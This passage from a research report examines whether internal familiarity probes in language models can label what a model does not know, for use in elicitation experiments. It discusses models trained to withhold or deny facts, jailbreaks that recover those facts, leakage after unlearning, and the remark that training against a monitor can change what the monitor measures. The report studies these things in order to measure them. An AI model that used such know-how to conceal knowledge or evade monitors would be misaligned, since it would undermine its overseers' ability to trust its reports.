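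There is less evidence that the signal is weak in models that do refuse. Gemma 4's familiarity scores predicted refusals among famous athletes but barely among obscure and invented ones, and the result for Llama 3.1 8B was slightly in the opposite direction. Familiarity may therefore matter mainly in borderline cases, while other factors determine the response once a name is clearly unfamiliar.

Researchers could test whether the signal comes too late by adding the same familiarity direction at successively later layers, at a strength the model reaches naturally. If adding it caused refusals at early layers but not at the layers where the signal normally appears, timing would be an obstacle. If it still caused refusals at those layers, the signal probably does not arrive too late to matter.

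The results for Gemma 4 12B best fit the explanation that the decision to answer depends on several signals. The model refused far more often for writers than for cities, although its vectors registered unfamiliar names in both groups. This explanation also fits the results of Kumaran and colleagues on confidence. But it could fit almost any pattern of refusals, so it needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

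One such test would vary familiarity and confidence separately. Researchers could ask questions, worded as similarly as possible, about familiar and unfamiliar people, including both easy and hard facts to guess for each group. They would then check whether familiarity still predicted refusals when the model was equally confident. If it did, they could steer familiarity at natural strength while holding confidence fixed, then do the reverse. The explanation would fail if only one of the two signals changed how often the model refused.

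## Whether the signal can serve as ground truth that a model does not know

A familiarity signal can identify invented athletes even in a model that never acts on the signal, such as Bielik. Someone testing an elicitation method might therefore use the signal to label the questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

A ground-truth label for what a model does not know has to be independent of the method under test, so that the method can't affect its own score. It has to be right about the specific fact in the question, not just the entity, and it has to stay correct when the model has a reason to conceal what it knows, since that is when people most want elicitation to work.

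### Independence from the method

The signal can meet the first requirement if the experimenter reads it before changing the model or its prompt. One run of the unmodified model on each question is enough to fix the labels, and no later prompt or training can change them. If the experimenter read the signal afterwards, a method that steers the model towards "familiar" would raise the score of every name, and the negative cases would disappear.

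Early labels still can't serve as ground truth if the method being tested relies on the same signal. Suppose a method makes the model answer when a probe's score is above 0.5 and decline otherwise, and the experimenter labels the questions with the same probe and threshold. The model will answer every question labeled "known" and decline every one labeled "unknown", so the method will get a perfect score even if the probe detects only odd spelling. This risk is realistic because steering along a familiarity direction is an obvious way to stop a model from refusing.

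A milder form of the problem can arise without steering. If unfamiliar names make a model more likely to refuse, as the experiments on Gemma 4 suggest, its refusals will tend to agree with familiarity labels whether or not those labels correctly identify what the model knows.

### Familiar names and stored answers

A model can be familiar with an entity but not know the answer to a question about it, or know the answer without being familiar with the entity. The examples in this table are plausible for a mid-sized model but have not been measured.

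| | The model holds the answer | The model does not hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | LeBron James's date of birth | The name of LeBron James's first schoolteacher |
| Unfamiliar name | The birth year of Farrokh Bulsara, if the model has learned from a few mentions that this was Freddie Mercury's original name | The birth date of Wilson Brown, the invented player |

The Bulsara example shows how a model can store a fact about a person under another name. The model may well be less accurate when a question uses the rarer name, as Che and Li found for other entities. An elicitation method that helps the model connect the two names would draw out a fact it already had. The case is less clear if the model never learned that Bulsara was Mercury, because a prompt that mentions the singer of Queen would then supply that connection. The experimenter would have to decide in advance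 whether this counts as elicitation.

Unlearning research offers some evidence that models can still access facts about a person without using the person's name. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models that had been made to unlearn particular people. For popular people, the models often reconstructed the forbidden name in their reasoning, with a leakage rate above 74%. For obscure people, the models didn't reconstruct the name but still linked the person's attributes directly to one another. These models had learned the names before unlearning, so the results don't show how often a model holds facts about someone whose name was never familiar to it.

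A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sorts 24 types of question by how easy they are to guess. Capital cities and professions are easier to guess than spouses, because there are only about 200 capitals and some professions are very common, while a person's spouse could be any of billions of people. Some of the questions that Ferrando and colleagues used, such as a film's genre, are fairly easy to guess. If 10% of guesses are right, a method that only stops refusals will produce 20 correct answers to 200 questions whose answers the model never learned. The experimenter could easily mistake those for recovered facts. Asking about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, as Gekhman and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

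A familiar name is even weaker evidence that the model has stored the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers is one example, and Brzezinka's results show that the problem can be common. Even for the most popular tenth of real entities, Qwen3 14B answered correctly only 16% of the time and PLLuM 12B only 43%. A label based on familiarity would mark most of these questions as known. If a model then made up an answer, the experimenter would record it as failed recall instead of fabrication.

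Wagner found a similar limitation in a probe for whether a question is answerable. In Gemma 2 2B, the probe's standardised score averaged 0.90 for questions the model answered correctly, 0.86 for those it answered wrongly and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions very well but was almost useless for telling which answers the model knew. When Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of training, the probe still placed them much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones. Training the probe with right and wrong answers in one class therefore does not fully explain the result.

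Separate probes trained to predict whether an answer was correct reached AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.88 across five models, so the models' vectors contained some information about correctness. An experimenter who needs labels for individual facts should therefore start with a probe trained on individual facts. But such a probe needs training labels, which usually come from the model's answers.

### Labels taken from the model's answers

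The KEEN probe and the latents in Gemma both depend on labels taken from the model's answers, so a fact that the model has stored but fails to produce is labeled unknown. A detector built from these labels may learn to repeat the error, and testing it on more labels of the same kind won't reveal this. If 16 of 100 "unknown" facts are stored, a detector that reproduces the labels exactly will have an AUROC of 1.0 and still be wrong about those 16.

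Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure how much a model knows beyond what it says. They start with a set of correct and incorrect answers to a question and a method of scoring them. They then define knowledge as

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers show six candidate answers, two correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by their probability ordered three pairs correctly, so K, the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, is 0.375. A linear probe on the model's vectors, read after the question and a candidate answer, ordered all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1.

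The study used about 1,700 questions for each of three chat models and sampled 1,000 answers to every question. For every model and type of question, the probe measured more knowledge than any score based on the model's outputs, including the probability that the model would call a proposed answer correct when asked. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B. These percentages are relative differences in ranking scores, so they don't mean that 40% of the models' facts are hidden.

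Negative labels based on repeated sampling may be wrong because a model may have stored an answer that it never gives. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. If both figures are shares of all questions, models may have stored the answers to about one in six of the questions that repeated sampling would label unknown.

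Chance probably doesn't explain most of these cases. For the questions about spouses, the published totals work out to more than 200 distinct candidates per question on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. The probe also can't simply have learned to prefer likely answers, even though its correct training examples were the models' top answers, because that preference would have counted against answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

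Familiarity could still explain some of the result. The correct answer is always a real person or company, while some of the sampled alternatives may be invented or garbled. A probe that responded to whether an answer was a familiar entity might rank the correct one first even if the model had stored no link between it and the question. Ranking each correct answer against real people or companies of similar fame would test this. Until that is done, one in six is better treated as a rough estimate of the share of doubtful labels than as a measured error rate.

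Some choices of training data reduce the circularity. Brzezinka's probe learned from real and invented names, so its training labels didn't depend on the model's answers. But a model may know nothing about a real person, so labels that correctly separate real names from invented ones may still be wrong about what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions the model usually answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They worried that a probe trained on ordinary data would learn whether the model knows the answer to a question instead of which answer is right, but they did not test this. Someone running an elicitation experiment might want a probe that learns whether the model knows the answer, but ordinary training data would still teach it to treat a fact as missing whenever the model answers wrongly, even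 if the model has stored that fact.

### Lacking a fact and withholding it

Models can also fail to give a fact because training has taught them not to. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classifies each answer by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it expresses it. The paper calls a wrong answer hallucination if the model lacks the knowledge. If the model has the knowledge but evades the question or answers it falsely, the paper calls this deception. That definition doesn't require intent, so "withholding" is a more neutral word.

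To create examples of withholding, the researchers took questions about cities, films, players and songs that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another, to make it evade 2,000 of these questions and answer another 2,000 falsely. They left the correct answers to another 4,000 unchanged. To check that the model had retained the facts, they used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's trained restrictions. For 75.4% of the evaded questions, at least one jailbreak produced the correct answer. After further screening, they kept 2,213 withheld facts, along with 900 facts the model still gave and 900 it had never given correctly.

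They then trained classifiers to distinguish withheld facts from missing ones, using the model's vectors at the last token of the entity's name. The classifiers were 81% accurate, but they labeled about 30% of withheld facts as missing. That is a serious error rate for a ground-truth label, because the model does know those facts. The classifiers had also been trained on examples of withheld facts from the same model, which an experimenter would usually lack.

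More encouragingly, Lu and colleagues' classifier mistook 44.5% of the facts the model still gave for withheld ones, and far fewer for missing ones. Training the model to withhold an answer may therefore have changed its vectors at the name relatively little. A label needs this to stay accurate when a model conceals what it knows. But the known entities had all been part of the preference training, while the unknown ones apparently had not, so the classifier could have partly detected that exposure. Training the model to keep giving its usual wrong answers for half of the unknown entities would help separate exposure from knowledge.

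Some of the labels are doubtful. Lu and colleagues give two full examples of missing knowledge, and in both the model's answer fits a better-known entity with the same name. Asked for the coordinates of Ardmore, Llama gave 34.2° N, 97.2° W. Those are the coordinates of Ardmore, Oklahoma, but the question was about a small town on the border of Alabama and Tennessee. Asked about the film "Tangled", Llama answered that it was a musical, which is true of the Disney film, but the dataset's answer was drama and thriller. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that an answer marked wrong may reflect an ambiguous question.

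The jailbreak check has the opposite weakness because it can count lucky guesses as stored facts. The researchers sampled ten answers for each strategy and accepted the fact if any of them was correct. If each attempt has a 10% chance of guessing right, ten independent attempts succeed about 65% of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

In one published example, about the altitude of the German town of Jarmen, the expected answer was 7 metres and the supposedly recovered answer was "70 metres".

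Lu and colleagues also steered the model by rotating its internal vectors. This turned 47% of evasions and about 45% of false answers into correct ones, but almost none of the answers to questions the model had never got right. They take this as causal evidence that the model lacks those facts. But they built the steering directions from the difference between withheld and correct answers, so steering may only have undone the preference training. That training had not covered the "missing" facts, and steering might not recover a fact that is hard to retrieve for some other reason.

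### Unlearning and trained denial

A more direct test would measure an existing familiarity signal before and after a model learns to deny knowing someone. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) describes suitable training, which counts as successful when the model answers "Unknown" to questions about a person such as Jackie Chan and still answers other questions normally. If a familiarity probe still gave Chan a high score after this training, that score would be a better guide to what the model had stored than the answer "Unknown". No published study appears to have run a test of this kind on known-entity latents or familiarity probes.

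The closest work is *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods for making Llama 3.1 8B forget real people. After one existing method, ReGLU, the model used the target's name in only 1.5% of its answers, but the probability it gave to words associated with that person over the first ten tokens was 13 times as high as before. Indirect and adversarial questions recovered information in 72% of cases, compared with 64% before unlearning. The paper's own method reduced this to 20%.

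These results are good evidence that a model can stay silent about a name and still have the facts. They don't show whether a familiarity signal would distinguish such a model from one that has lost the facts, because they measure only the model's outputs. Gottesman and Geva's experiment comes closer to testing this, since KEEN scores stayed up for entities on which Llama 2's answers got worse after further training. But the forgetting was accidental, and the model had not learned to deny anything.

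Researchers could test the signal on invented people. They could train one copy of a model on biographies of 200 such people, then train it to answer that it doesn't know them. A second copy would get only the denial training. Both copies would decline the same questions, but only the first could have stored the answers. If the signal differed between the two copies, it would be responding to something from the biographies that remained after the denial training. To check that this was more than exposure to the names, researchers could train a third copy on texts that mention the names but give no information about the people.

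Even a good result would not apply to every kind of concealment, because training a model against a monitor may change the activity the monitor measures without removing what the monitor was meant to detect.

### The effect of a 10% error rate

Suppose a model does not know the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and a detector based on familiarity is right 90% of the time on both the known and the unknown questions. The detector labels 180 of the 200 unknown questions correctly, but it also labels 80 of the 800 known questions as unknown. The model therefore knows the answers to 80 of the 260 questions labelled unknown, or 31%.

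A perfect elicitation method would draw out those 80 answers, which the model lacks according to the labels. If the experimenter counted every answer to an "unknown" question as a fabrication, this method would have a fabrication rate of 31%. A weaker method that drew out only half of the stored answers and never made anything up would have a rate of 15%, so it would look safer because it elicited less of what the model knows.

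If the experimenter checked the 80 answers, found them correct and changed their labels, the labels would depend on the method being tested. Some lucky guesses would also be relabelled as knowledge.

The size of the problem depends on how many of the questions are truly unknown. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Truly unknown, of 1,000 | Labelled unknown | Of these, actually known |
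|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | 95 (68%) |
| 200 | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 500 | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| 800 | 740 | 20 (3%) |

If the detector still caught 90% of the 200 unknown questions, it could mislabel at most about 1.2% of the known ones before known questions made up 5% of those it labeled unknown.

Accuracy may also fall below 90% outside carefully chosen test sets. Wagner's probes for unanswerable questions were nearly perfect on SelfAware, but similar probes reached AUROCs of only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit users, some of which rest on a false assumption. CREPE tests for false assumptions rather than unfamiliar names, but the result shows that a detector's performance can depend heavily on how much the two groups of questions differ.

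The calculation also treats errors as random within each class, but the known questions that get the wrong label will probably be about obscure people or unusual names. These may well be the questions that a model is most likely to decline even though it holds the answer, which are the ones an elicitation method most needs to recover. No source has measured this overlap, but if it is large, the labels will be least reliable on those questions.

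### Three ways to use the signal

An experimenter could use the signal as the only label, as a screen for controls made another way, or as one of several measures that must agree. Nobody appears to have compared these uses in an elicitation experiment, so the comparison here relies on arithmetic and results from other settings.

The best argument for using the signal alone is that it covers real questions about obscure people, for which no constructed control exists. It also takes little compute and doesn't depend on whether the model is willing to answer. If the signal's errors were random, they would shrink the measured difference between two methods without changing which scored higher, as long as each method treated all stored facts alike and all missing facts alike. An experimenter with thousands of questions might accept the smaller difference for a first comparison.

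The signal's errors probably aren't random, and mislabeled cases can make a better method look worse. Because the label is read from the name alone, it also can't show that a model lacks a particular fact about someone it recognizes, such as LeBron James. The signal therefore shouldn't be the only label in an experiment whose conclusion depends on cases where the model does not know.

Screening leaves a much smaller share of known names among the controls, because nearly all of the names are unknown to begin with. Suppose the experimenter has 200 invented or post-cutoff names, and the model happens to know something about 10 of them, perhaps because an invented name belongs to a real person. The same 90% detector would remove 9 of those 10, along with 19 of the 190 unknown names. Of the 172 controls left, the model would know something about one (0.6%).

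The number of good controls lost depends heavily on how the experimenter applies the screen. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent fired on few of the songs released after training, so removing the titles on which it fires would discard few good controls. But the unknown-entity latent failed to fire on nearly half of the songs, so keeping only the titles on which it fires would discard many.

The main objection to screening is that it may make the test too easy. The 19 clean names it removes are those that look most familiar to the model, and they may also be the most likely to make it invent an answer. Removing them could lead an experimenter to underestimate how often a method causes fabrication. Reporting results before and after the screen would show how much removing these names changes the estimate. Screening also can't fix a poor set of controls, because it can't confirm that a model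 lacks a particular fact about an obscure real person.

Wagner's work suggests a way to check a screen, and also that a strict screen may reject most sound questions. Wagner set a threshold for accepting questions on one group of examples, then used a separate group to certify that the model would answer no more than 15% of questions with false assumptions. Four of five models passed, but in the reported results the threshold accepted only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5 14B accepted just 8 of 77 questions with false assumptions, or about 10%, but failed because with so few examples the true rate could have been as high as 18%. A screen for unknown entities needs the same kind of separate test, with enough examples to support the error rate the experimenter wants to claim.

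Combining the signal with other measures can help with real questions that have no constructed control. In the earlier example, suppose the experimenter keeps a negative label only when a second detector, also 90% accurate, agrees. If the two detectors make independent errors, 162 unknown and 8 known questions remain, so contamination falls from 31% to about 5%. If the second detector is also wrong about half of the 80 known questions that the first mislabelled, 40 remain and contamination is about 20%. If it is wrong about all 80, requiring agreement doesn't reduce contamination.

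Repeated sampling is a natural second measure because it tests a particular fact. It will miss many answers that the model rarely produces. An answer with a probability of 0.1% per sample has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Sampling can also make guesses look like knowledge. A model guessing at random among about 200 capitals would name the right one at least once in 1,000 samples more than 99% of the time. Experimenters should therefore use questions that are hard to guess and record how often the correct answer appears, not just whether it appears.

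Familiarity and sampling will probably be wrong on some of the same questions, because an obscure name may both look unfamiliar and make a stored fact hard to retrieve. Concealment could add to these shared errors, since a model trained to evade a question may evade it in every sample. A probe like the one Gekhman and colleagues trained could catch some of these cases by ranking the correct answer against alternatives, but this takes more work and has its own uncertainties. The experimenter should leave questions unlabelled when the measures disagree and report how many there are, because discarding them without comment would again leave only the easy cases.

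Combining the familiarity signal with an elicitation method is more useful with controls, such as questions about invented people, which can help show when the signal's labels are wrong. If the method gets a model to give correct, hard-to-guess answers to many real questions labelled unknown, but the model still declines questions about invented people, the method has probably recovered stored facts. The familiarity signal alone can't show this, because it labels both the real and the invented people unknown.
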